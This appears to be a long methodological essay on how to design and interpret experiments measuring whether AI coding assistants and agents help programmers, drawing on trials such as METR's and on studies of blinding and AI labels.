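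A later team can check for this with little effort before recruiting anyone, by running the archived prompts through a current model and grading the results the same way. If the new model makes similar mistakes less often, reweighting may be enough. If it solves every task, the team needs harder tasks, and any difference from the old results could then come from the tasks, the model or the participants. The team could at least test whether the participants had changed by giving some of the new ones the old tasks and outputs.

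## What do fixed outputs leave out, and what do trials of live tools show?

When researchers generate a tool's outputs in advance, participants judge and use the code but do nothing to get it. With a live tool they also have to ask for it, which takes time and affects what they receive. Fixing the outputs removes at least five activities:

- **Writing prompts.** The researcher writes the prompt, so participants spend no time on it and can't write a bad one.
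- **Waiting.** The output is there from the start. Participants in the 2019 study had their patches at once, although Prophet took longer than a whole session, on average, to find one.
- **Asking follow-up questions.** Someone who doubts a patch can't ask about it or request a new version. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students sent the agent about six prompts each while building one small game.
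- **Choosing when to ask.** Participants receive output whether or not they would have wanted it. In RealHumanEval, people were much more likely to accept suggestions they had requested.
- **Running several agents.** With a live tool, a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another in the meantime.

Fixed outputs leave out writing prompts and waiting for responses, which makes a tool look better than it is. They also leave out follow-up questions and parallel agents, which would make the tool look worse. Leaving out the choice of when to use the tool could bias the result in either direction, since people may reserve it for tasks it does well or waste time using it on tasks it does badly. A result from fixed outputs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the value of the live tool.

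Some of these activities also affect the rest of a programmer's work. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they switched between tasks more often and reached deep focus less often when working with AI. An experiment that gives programmers finished patches would miss any harm this switching does to their work.

### Prompts that few people write

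A tool may be able to produce good code that its users rarely ask for. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission.

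In the instructions, the researchers said they would judge security as well as function. But only seven people mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of them copied the words from the task description. None of the finished programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

The researchers then reopened 38 of the saved conversations and added one more prompt asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". On the connection task, this corrected 13 of the 14 programs that could have used an outdated encryption protocol. It helped much less on the Gmail task, where Copilot overlooked several flaws.

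If Mousavi and colleagues had run a fixed-output experiment, the result would have depended on which prompt they chose. Including the security request would have given participants better code than Copilot's users usually got, but leaving it out would not have shown what a well-informed user could get. Even better output might not have been enough, since one participant asked for a security review, received useful advice, and finished without following it.

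### Fixed and open prompts in one experiment

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of task. They built LEAP, a Python editor with an AI assistant that offers five suggestions at a time. LEAP also shows the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them as the code changes. Eight participants had this display, while nine others had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

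All participants did two fixed-prompt tasks, with ten minutes for each, and saw the same five suggestions. They also did one open-prompt task, with no time limit, in which they could ask the assistant for anything.

One fixed-prompt task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and, in a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was correct. Three of the nine people without the display submitted code that handled ties incorrectly. One of them had relied on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In the other task, which used a table of data about dogs, two suggestions were correct. Three people without the display ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions.

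Nobody with the display made either kind of mistake. Ferdowsi and colleagues tested each task separately and found no significant difference (p = 0.206 for each). The six failures came from five people, because one person failed both tasks. Five of the nine people without the display failed at least one task, compared with none of the eight with it, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. This result is only suggestive, because this way of counting was chosen after the results were known.

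The open-prompt tasks could not support this analysis. Participants asked different questions and received different code, so a person who submitted a wrong program might have judged badly or been unlucky with the suggestions. The researchers could still measure how much of the session people spent reading suggestions:

| Task | With the display (median) | Without the display (median) |
|---|---|---|
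| Letter pairs (fixed prompt) | 25% | 37% |
| Table of dogs (fixed prompt) | 14% | 30% |
| Rewriting strings (open prompt) | 6% | 15% |
| Drawing a chart (open prompt) | 8% | 9% |

Only the difference for the table of dogs was significant. The open-prompt comparisons had about four people per group, and Ferdowsi and colleagues advise interpreting them cautiously.

In the open-prompt tasks, however, people spent much of their time breaking the problem into parts and writing prompts, so reading suggestions took up a smaller share of the session than in the fixed-prompt tasks. Halving the reading time of people without the display would save 15% to 18% of a fixed-prompt session but only 4% to 8% of an open-prompt one. The open-prompt tasks were also harder, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an experiment with fixed outputs is likely to exaggerate how much time a better display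 would save in ordinary work.

### Eleven minutes of asking

Asking an AI assistant for help can take as much time as its answers save. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers 35 minutes to do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks.

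The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster (p = 0.39). Screen recordings showed that some spent up to 11 minutes typing questions or thinking about what to type, and up to six minutes on a single question. Some asked as many as 15 questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute the lack of a speed-up to this. With fixed outputs, everyone would have had the correct solution from the start, and the experiment would mostly have measured how fast people could copy it.

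People also used the assistant in different ways. Four who had it write all their code took 19.5 minutes on average, while four who repeatedly asked it to find errors or check their work took 31. But they chose these approaches themselves, and people who were already struggling probably asked for more help, so the figures don't show that asking for help caused the delay.

Average time may also understate the benefit. Four of the 26 developers without the assistant failed to finish the second task in time, while everyone with it finished. If the researchers recorded these four as taking 35 minutes, the control group's average is too low. However, the assistant's users scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz about Trio.

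In a pilot study with 20 people, by contrast, the developers with the assistant were significantly faster (p = 0.03). Recordings showed that those without it were struggling with ordinary Python, such as how to format a string. Because the experiment was supposed to be about Trio, Shen and Tamkin added hints on Python syntax to the main study, where the advantage in speed was no longer significant. The pilot was so small that this change could be chance, but we would also expect it if the assistant had saved time mainly by supplying syntax that a short list of hints could supply equally well. The hints gave participants the syntax, just as naming the faulty line gave them its location in the 2019 study.

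### Tools, interfaces and habits together

In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer with AI, a figure that includes all the time they spent using a live tool in real work. The tasks came from the developers' own projects, and each was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no slowdown to a large one.

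The 19% slowdown combines the effects of the generated code's quality, the tools' interfaces and the developers' habits. It could come from time spent fixing poor code or from time spent requesting good code. Habits matter because the developers chose when to use AI, and anyone who never used it would have worked at their normal speed. They expected AI to save time, so they had no reason to limit their use.

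METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026 and gave reasons to distrust them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
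| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results differs significantly from zero. But for the returning developers, the change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce (p would be about 0.02 if the two estimates were independent). This is some evidence that AI had become more useful to these developers, or that they had become better at using it, but only ten of the original 16 took part again.

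### Why METR distrusts the later figures

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse. The trial therefore lacked many of the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

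Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, for an average saving of 18.5%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 is only about 11%. Random assignment can't correct for the withheld tasks because they never enter the trial.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the unaided tasks they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it is.

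METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower limits on the true speed-up. All the problems described so far would make AI look less useful than it was, but another could make it look more useful. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Suppose someone spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, does other work for 40 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task took 15 minutes of active time and 55 minutes in total. If it would have taken 45 minutes by hand, AI cut the active time by two-thirds but raised the total time by 22%. If developers reported only their active time, the speed-up could have looked large even if switching between tasks slowed their other work.

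A later analysis of the same data supports METR's concern about withheld tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers said they had withheld tasks of this kind, so a complete sample would probably have shown a larger average speed-up.

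METR considered assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part, and differences between developers would make the result less precise.

Another solution is to give everyone some AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on the same task, making a script for training a language model run faster. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had up to eight hours of active time, which excluded waiting for the model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

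Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, and participants could not withhold difficult tasks. But the pilot measured one model's advantage over another, not how much faster either model made people than they would have been without AI. It also covered only one task, and a newer model's advantage may be smaller on others.

Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. As AI use spreads, comparison groups with restricted AI will probably become more common than groups with none.

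### When the control group uses AI

In a live trial, people assigned to work without AI can use it anyway without the researchers knowing. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group did so. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers then recruited from a different platform, where they could record participants' screens and confirm that the control group did not use AI.

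Mousavi and colleagues also recorded screens. Of the 49 developers who completed both tasks, they excluded five for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task without Copilot. They acknowledge that they "could not guarantee full compliance" from the rest, and a screen recording can't show someone reading an answer on their phone.

On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Secret AI use in the control group can't easily explain this gap, because it would have helped that group and made the gap smaller. It is a bigger problem when a trial finds no difference, since the two groups may have performed alike because both used AI.

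Excluding control participants who broke the rules by using AI can create a new bias. If they turned to AI because they were stuck, the remaining control group would be people who found the task easier. The comparison would then understate Copilot's benefit, although the effect is probably small with only five exclusions.

In companies, developers in the control group may get legitimate access to the tool. The largest set of field experiments, by Cui and colleagues, gave randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company access to Copilot. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the result as an average productivity gain of 26% among 4,867 developers, mostly from junior staff. But some developers in the control groups got access to Copilot before the comparison ended. Other field experiments have been less favourable. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line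 AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes them as split between a significant rise in pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and no significant change.

When some control developers use the tool and some treated developers ignore it, the difference between the groups understates its effect on users. Suppose Copilot raises a user's output by 20%, and 60% of the treated group and 15% of the control group use it. The groups differ in use by 45 percentage points, so their output differs by about 9%, which is 45% of 20%. A researcher who knows what share of each group used Copilot can recover the 20% effect by dividing 9% by 0.45.

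The correction assumes that being offered Copilot affects people's output only by changing whether they use it. This would be false if, for example, the treated group also received training in programming. The resulting estimate applies only to people whose use depended on the offer, not to enthusiasts who would have found a way to get Copilot anyway or people who would never have used it. The correction can't be made when people use Copilot secretly, because the researcher doesn't know the 15%.

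### What an average of many trials can tell

Combining trials gives a more precise average, but it can't separate causes that the original trials didn't separate. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 productivity results from 14 studies that compared programming with and without AI. Because the studies measured different things, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between the group averages divided by the usual spread between individuals.

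The average effect was a moderate benefit of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. But the results varied far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Maier and colleagues estimated, about 95% of them lie between −0.6 and 1.3. So a new trial could easily find a slowdown without contradicting the average.

Maier and colleagues then looked for features of the studies that might explain the variation. Interface type did not (p = 0.64), but their data could hardly have shown an interface effect. They had only two categories, GitHub Copilot and everything else. Copilot has offered both autocomplete and chat, and the second category ranged from Cursor to little-known tools such as ClueBot. Because each study compared AI with no AI, comparing interfaces also meant comparing different participants, tasks and models.

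They had also planned to examine the underlying model, but had to drop it because descriptions varied too much and several studies did not name the exact model. Their list gives no model for five of the 16 results and only "Sonnet", without a version, for METR's 2025 trial. They also dropped task type because they could find no useful way to group the tasks. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether better models help programmers more.

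The researchers suggest that model capability may not be the main cause of productivity gains, because the average gain stayed about the same as they added newer studies. This is weak evidence, because each new study was averaged with all the earlier ones, so the average could move only slowly. Also, nine of the 11 results with a named model came from GPT-3.5 or an older model.

The average effect varied with the setting, from 0.73 in laboratories to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that short, tidy laboratory tasks exaggerate the benefit. This is plausible, but the settings also differed in what the researchers measured. All seven laboratory results are task times, compared with only two of the nine others. The rest count lines of code or commits (saved sets of changes), and a developer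 can finish a task sooner without making more commits. Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed, so this problem is not confined to one meta-analysis.

Study quality may also affect the results. The average effect was 0.50 in studies at higher risk of bias and 0.08 in those at lower risk. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but it suggests the overall average may be too high.

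### Choosing between the two methods

Whether a study takes place in a laboratory or a workplace is separate from whether it uses fixed outputs or a live tool. Participants in the laboratory studies that Maier and colleagues combined generally used live tools, and Shen and Tamkin's live trial consisted of two short exercises with an unfamiliar library. A fixed-output experiment could use real bugs from the participants' own projects. Letting people write prompts makes an experiment more realistic in one respect, but it doesn't make the tasks more like ordinary work.

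Fixed outputs are better for finding out whether the output helps. Everyone judges the same code, so the researcher knows which suggestions were wrong and can see what people did with them. Ferdowsi and colleagues could identify who had missed the rule about ties only because they knew that all five suggestions were faulty. However, the code may be better or worse than what participants would have obtained themselves, and they put no effort into getting it.

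A live trial is better for finding out whether a tool helps its users, because it includes the time they spend writing prompts and the mistakes they make in them. But a disappointing result gives little guidance on what to change. After METR's first trial, a company could have bought a better model, changed its editor or taught its developers when to work without AI, and the 19% slowdown was no reason to prefer any of these. Field experiments have a similar limit. As *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out, they compare working with and without AI, so they don't show which AI to choose.

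Testing both fixed patches and a live tool on the same tasks, with the same model and similar programmers, would show more than either test alone. If 70% of people succeeded with fixed patches but only 50% with the live tool, the code would be good enough, and the tool's developers should make it easier to obtain. If the results were reversed, the benefit would come from interacting with the tool, such as by asking for an explanation or rejecting a bad patch and requesting another.

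## Does it matter if participants know that an AI wrote the code?

People using a live tool know that an AI is helping, which may change how hard they work, how carefully they check the code and how they rate the result, regardless of the code's quality. Drug trials deal with such expectation effects by not telling patients whether they are taking the drug or an identical-looking placebo. A fake coding assistant wouldn't work as a placebo, because participants would soon notice that it never wrote anything useful. But if the code is written before the session, researchers can show it without saying who or what wrote it.

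### An AI that did nothing

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether believing that an AI is involved is enough to change performance. In the second of two online experiments, 75 people unscrambled 40 words without help and 40 more while an AI supposedly watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. There was no AI, and the puzzles came in random order both times.

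People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the sham AI and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher with it. But they solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported statistics, is about −5 to +6 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. The first experiment, with 255 people in three groups, found no significant difference in performance either.

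A later experiment did find a very small change in performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. For half of the 400 trials, participants believed that an AI was adapting the pace to their stress levels. With the sham AI, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% without it. Practice had a much larger effect, speeding people up by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the session to the second.

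Kloft and colleagues told about half of their 64 participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse, but these participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, some had to answer questions about the negative description correctly before they could continue. Those participants no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected it to make them faster. So researchers can't count on a negative description to cancel out participants' enthusiasm for a tool.

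Neither experiment involved programming, and a seven-millisecond saving on a split-second decision is weak evidence about a task that takes hours. The self-rating results are easier to apply to programming. High expectations could explain why the developers in METR's 2025 trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up, even if those expectations had no effect on how long they took.

### The same code with and without an AI label

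To test how knowing that an AI wrote code affects programmers, a researcher can keep the code the same and change only who they believe wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 software practitioners review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before October 2021, but comments attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Each passage had the AI label for some participants and not for others.

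Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages. Their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which suggests they read it no more closely. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code to make the reviews realistic but did not count how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time led to better reviews.

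The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, for example as a requirement to check the code against. Either this side information or the highlighting could have held people's attention, whatever they thought of AI. Labelling the other passages as a colleague's work, with the same highlighting and a description of the task, would have isolated the effect of the supposed author.

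*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found no effect of an AI label on people's opinions. In it, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The message with each piece named a human author, and the researchers randomly varied whether it said that the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer.

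Saying that the author had used AI changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 on a standardised scale (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). It did not detectably change ratings of the code or the number of comments reviewers left. Giving the author a senior title raised the competence rating by 0.18 and the code rating by 0.15, though the code was identical.

Some engineers may have missed the AI label, which was one part of a short message, and anyone who missed it would appear unbiased. The researchers did not ask whether people had noticed the label, but reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on labelled code (12%) and in 7 of 236 on unlabelled code (3%). So some people noticed it, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

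Earlier studies, as Butler and colleagues summarise them, did find a penalty for using AI. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, which may be why no penalty appeared. In a brain-imaging study from before language models, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written. That label described a machine working alone, whereas Microsoft's engineers judged a person who had used a tool and remained responsible for the code.

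The effect of a label seems to depend on the reader and on how the label describes the human's role, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from other results.

### Label the code, hide its source or rename the tool?

The 2019 patch study labelled its patches as machine-made, so it measured how useful patches are to people who, like users of a real repair tool, know their source and have reason to be wary. If participants had thought the patches came from a colleague, they might have adopted more of them. That would often have been a mistake, because four of every five patches were wrong.

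Eladawy and colleagues did not tell participants whether a person or a program had written a suggestion, or whether it was correct, so their results are closer to measuring the value of the code itself. Hiding the source also let them count some sessions in two conditions, because an unlabeled machine patch and an identical fix by the developers were the same treatment. Participants still form some idea of where an anonymous patch came from, but blinding makes those ideas similar across the groups.

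Comparisons of two AI tools often use neutral names, as in the comparison of Aporia with Claude Code. Participants then know that both tools are AI, but not which one the researchers built, so they can't favour it out of politeness. The eye-tracking study used an invented tool name for a different reason, to keep people's experience with a familiar product from affecting their reviews. In a live trial, researchers can also hide which of two models is answering, even though participants know they are using an AI.

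As with the interface, whether to tell participants that an AI wrote the code depends on what the study is trying to find out. A company choosing a tool should tell them, because its own programmers will know when they use it. Someone comparing the quality of human and AI code should hide the source, because participants' attitudes to AI will otherwise affect the result.

Even the direction of the label's effect can depend on the quality of the patches. Suppose that a label makes people throw out one patch in ten that they would otherwise have accepted, without regard to whether it is correct, and write their own fix instead. In Eladawy's experiment, people without a suggestion succeeded 38% of the time. Throwing out a correct patch replaces a sure success with a 38% chance, and throwing out a wrong one replaces a sure failure with the same chance. If a share *g* of the patches is correct,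 the average change in the success rate for each discarded patch is:

(1 − *g*) × 38% − *g* × 62% = 38% − *g*

Indiscriminate distrust therefore helps users when fewer than 38% of the patches are correct and harms them above that rate. The same warning label could protect users of an early repair tool but harm users of a current agent.

### Handing the code to another developer

Researchers can study AI-written code apart from the experience of using AI by passing the code to someone else. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in two stages with a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first stage, developers extended the recipe search, with or without an AI assistant of their choice. They produced 39 working programs with AI and 37 without. In the second stage, 75 new developers each received one of these programs and extended the search again,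 without AI. Professional developers wrote about 95% of the 151 programs from both stages.

In the first stage, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, but Borg and colleagues did not randomly assign developers to use it. To discourage rule-breaking, they gave AI to developers who already used it habitually and liked it, and drew the comparison group from the rest. The AI group contained more beginners in Java and fewer advanced developers. The 30.7% also includes any effect of the AI group's enthusiasm for the tools, along with the effects of the tools' code, interfaces and prompts.

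In the second stage, 40 developers were randomly assigned code from the AI group and 35 code from the other group.

| Second stage | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to 38) |
| Mean code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.12) |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to 1 point) |
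| Mean self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

None of the differences is significant. The quality score, CodeHealth, deducts points for patterns that make code hard to follow, and is a product of the lead author's employer. A second analysis, which adjusted for the original developer's skill and experience with AI, found a small gain in quality of 0.10 when a habitual AI user had written the original code with AI. The difference between having an advanced Java developer and a beginner as the original developer was somewhat larger, at 0.16.

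With 75 people, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The interval for time runs from an hour and a half saved to more than half an hour lost, so the result is weak evidence that AI-assisted code is as easy to change as other code. The times are also rough, because about half of the participants in the two stages took breaks and many of them later estimated how long they had worked.

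The second stage is still the cleaner experiment because its groups differed only in the code they received, as in an experiment with pre-generated patches. Nobody in it used AI, so the groups could not differ in how they wrote prompts, how long they waited for answers or how much they liked the tool.

However, the code written with AI and the code written without it came from different kinds of developer as well as different ways of working. If people who like AI tend to write clearer or messier Java anyway, that difference would show up in the second-stage results along with any effect of AI, even though the second stage was randomised. Borg and colleagues could adjust for the first-stage developers' stated skill, but not for differences they had not measured. Randomising AI use in the first stage would have solved this, but more people might have ignored their instructions.

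Dropout is another concern. Only 75 of the 225 developers assigned to the second stage submitted a working program. If one kind of code made people quit more often, comparing only those who finished would leave out the people it hindered most.

### Maintainers judge the work of agents

Experiments with agents can hide the source of the code more easily than experiments with assistants that offer suggestions during the work, because an agent delivers a finished change that a reviewer can judge without seeing the agent. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, to review patches for the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by agents running five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR used patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified.

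The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier review of 18 tasks, used METR's own staff as reviewers. METR lists both the switch to maintainers and the blinding as improvements.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of these had once been good enough. Maintainers disagree about style, and a project's standards change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points,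 and about a third of it would have been due to the maintainers' strictness with human and AI patches alike.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the 95% confidence interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. For this reason alone, the model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

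The gap also doesn't measure how people and agents differ in ability, because the human patches had already been reviewed and revised, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so current agents may do better.

### Could the reviewers tell?

Participants may still recognise AI-written code when the author's name is removed. METR says its maintainers could have recognised typical AI mistakes or style, and could have remembered human patches already in their projects. Remembering that a patch had been accepted would probably make a maintainer more likely to accept it again, which would widen the gap between human and AI acceptance rates. Some agents also left debugging files in their patches. METR removed these files from later patches, but for the first few it only told maintainers to ignore them.

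In the first stage of Borg and colleagues' experiment, comments and program size both gave clues to whether a developer had used AI. Developers had added comments in 79% of the programs written with AI and 54% of those written without it. Someone who guessed "AI" whenever they saw new comments would have been right about 63% of the time. Size was a useful clue for fewer programs, but a more reliable one. Four developers with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The questionnaire at the end of the second stage included no question about whether participants thought AI had helped write the code they received.

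The simplest way to test blinding is to ask participants, after they have given their verdicts, to guess the source of each piece of code, say how sure they are and give a reason. Kloft and colleagues checked their deception in a similar way. Of their 64 participants, 27 fully believed in the AI, 27 were somewhat suspicious and 10 did not believe in it.

The share of correct guesses can mislead when one source is more common. In METR's study, a maintainer who called every patch AI-written would have been right 86% of the time without being able to tell the two kinds apart. The researcher should compare how often people guess "AI" for AI-written patches and for human-written ones. If the two rates are equal, the blinding has worked.

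If reviewers guess "AI" more often for the agents' patches, they may be doing so because they found those patches broken. In that case, the guess follows from the verdict and could not have biased it. To separate this effect from bias, the researcher can show the patches to other programmers who only guess the source and don't review the code. Their guesses measure how recognisable each patch is, independently of the reviewers' verdicts. If the gap in verdicts between human and agent patches is just as large among patches that these programmers can't tell apart, recognition is unlikely to have caused it.

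Researchers can also remove clues by deleting comments, formatting all the code with the same program and comparing patches of similar size. But some clues are also faults. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, and tidying it up would have hidden those problems. Reviewers could instead use a tidied copy to judge whether a patch works, then see the original to judge its style.

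## How can one experiment separate information, content and interface?

None of the experiments described so far had all five groups from the online-shop example. Liang and colleagues compared three groups of students, who had no patches, plain patches, or the same patches in a tool. Cambronero and colleagues compared people who knew only the faulty line with people who also had patches. An experiment with all five groups would measure every step on the same bugs, with people from the same pool.

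### Five arms

Suppose researchers want to know how a current coding agent helps developers fix bugs. They choose twelve real bugs and have the agent write a patch for each before the sessions. Each participant stays in one arm and spends up to 40 minutes on each of two bugs.

| Arm | What participants have | What the difference from the row above estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided (Y₀) | Bug report, code, tests and an ordinary editor | |
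| Informed (Y₁) | + a sheet of the facts that the agent's patch gives away | The value of the side information |
| Plain patch (Y₂) | + the agent's patch in a text file | The value of the proposed code to someone who already has those facts |
| Patch in the tool (Y₃) | + the agent's own screen for reviewing and applying changes, with the prompt box switched off | The value of the display and of one-click insertion |
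| Live tool (Y₄) | + the prompt box | The value of asking questions and requesting new patches, minus the time this takes |

The information sheet needs the most care. An agent's patch may change several files and come with a paragraph about the cause of the bug. The researchers have to read each patch and write down what a reader would learn from it, such as "the fault is in the discount check, and no other file needs to change". They also have to decide whether the agent's explanation goes on the sheet or stays with the patch. Y₂ − Y₁ is the value of the code alone if the explanation goes on the sheet, and the value of the code and explanation together if it stays with the patch. Either choice is reasonable, but the researchers should make it before they see any results. They can check that people in the informed arm read the sheet by asking them at the end of the session where the fault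 was.

The live arm also has two versions. In the table's version, participants start with the sheet and the prepared patch, so only the prompt box is new. In the other, they start with only an empty prompt box, as real users do, and may get a different patch or none. A company that wants to know how useful the tool is as shipped needs the second version, but subtracting Y₃ from its outcome would mix the effect of prompting with the effect of losing the sheet and the prepared patch.

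The unaided arm is harder to interpret than it used to be. Of the 16 developers in the experiment by Chou and colleagues, 15 used AI coding tools several times a day. If such people work unaided, the experiment measures how they perform without a tool they rely on, and they may perform worse than if they had never used one.

The researchers can add a sixth condition that needs no participants, in which they grade the agent's patches exactly as the agent wrote them. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for people working with coding agents, has a similar condition, in which Copilot works alone with up to 25 automatic attempts. In its other conditions, people work alone or use Copilot freely. If the agent's patches were right for 80% of the bugs and people who had them succeeded 70% of the time, the participants would have done better to accept every patch unread.

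### Which arms a question needs

Few questions need all five arms:

| Question | Arms |
|---|---|
| Is the tool worth buying? | Unaided, and live with an empty prompt box |
| Would a tool that only points to the fault do nearly as well? | Unaided, informed, plain patch |
| Does the generated code help someone who knows where the fault is? | Informed, plain patch |
| Does the agent's screen help people use the same patches? | Plain patch, patch in the tool |
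| Does it help to be able to ask for more? | Patch in the tool, live |

Dropping arms leaves more people for the remaining ones. But keeping all the arms lets readers see whether a small content effect comes with a large information effect or with no benefit from the tool at all.

Neighbouring differences share an arm, so an error in that arm's score affects both. If the plain-patch arm happens to get weaker programmers and scores six points too low, the content effect comes out six points too small and the interface effect six points too large. This chance imbalance alone could make it look as if the code was useless and a good display made up for it. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing everyone's skill beforehand and assigning people at random within each skill level.

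### An interface with nothing to show

The five arms form a ladder. The usual alternative, a two-by-two factorial design, would test every combination of content (patch or no patch) and interface (plain files or the agent's screen). One of those four combinations is the agent's screen without a patch. Its users would have an empty window, and would either ignore it or waste time looking for its missing contents.

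Without a sensible fourth group, researchers can't tell what the interface does on its own. Liang and colleagues' students fixed 24 bugs without patches, 28 with plain patches and 39 with patches in the filter. Suppose students with an empty filter would also have fixed 24. The filter would then add 11 fixes when there are patches and none when there aren't. Averaging the two gives a "main effect" of 5.5 fixes, which describes neither situation because the filter's whole effect is an interaction, meaning that it depends on whether students have patches.

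Researchers can fill the grid by choosing different factors. The agent's screen could highlight the faulty line without proposing a change, so the interface would have something to show in every group. Or everyone could have a patch, and the second factor could be whether it is correct or plausible but wrong. This version would show whether the screen helps people reject bad code, which can't be seen in the ladder because it averages over good and bad patches. It needs more people, though, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and so combines the random error of four groups instead of two. Detecting an interaction of a given size takes about twice as many people in each group as detecting a simple difference of that size.

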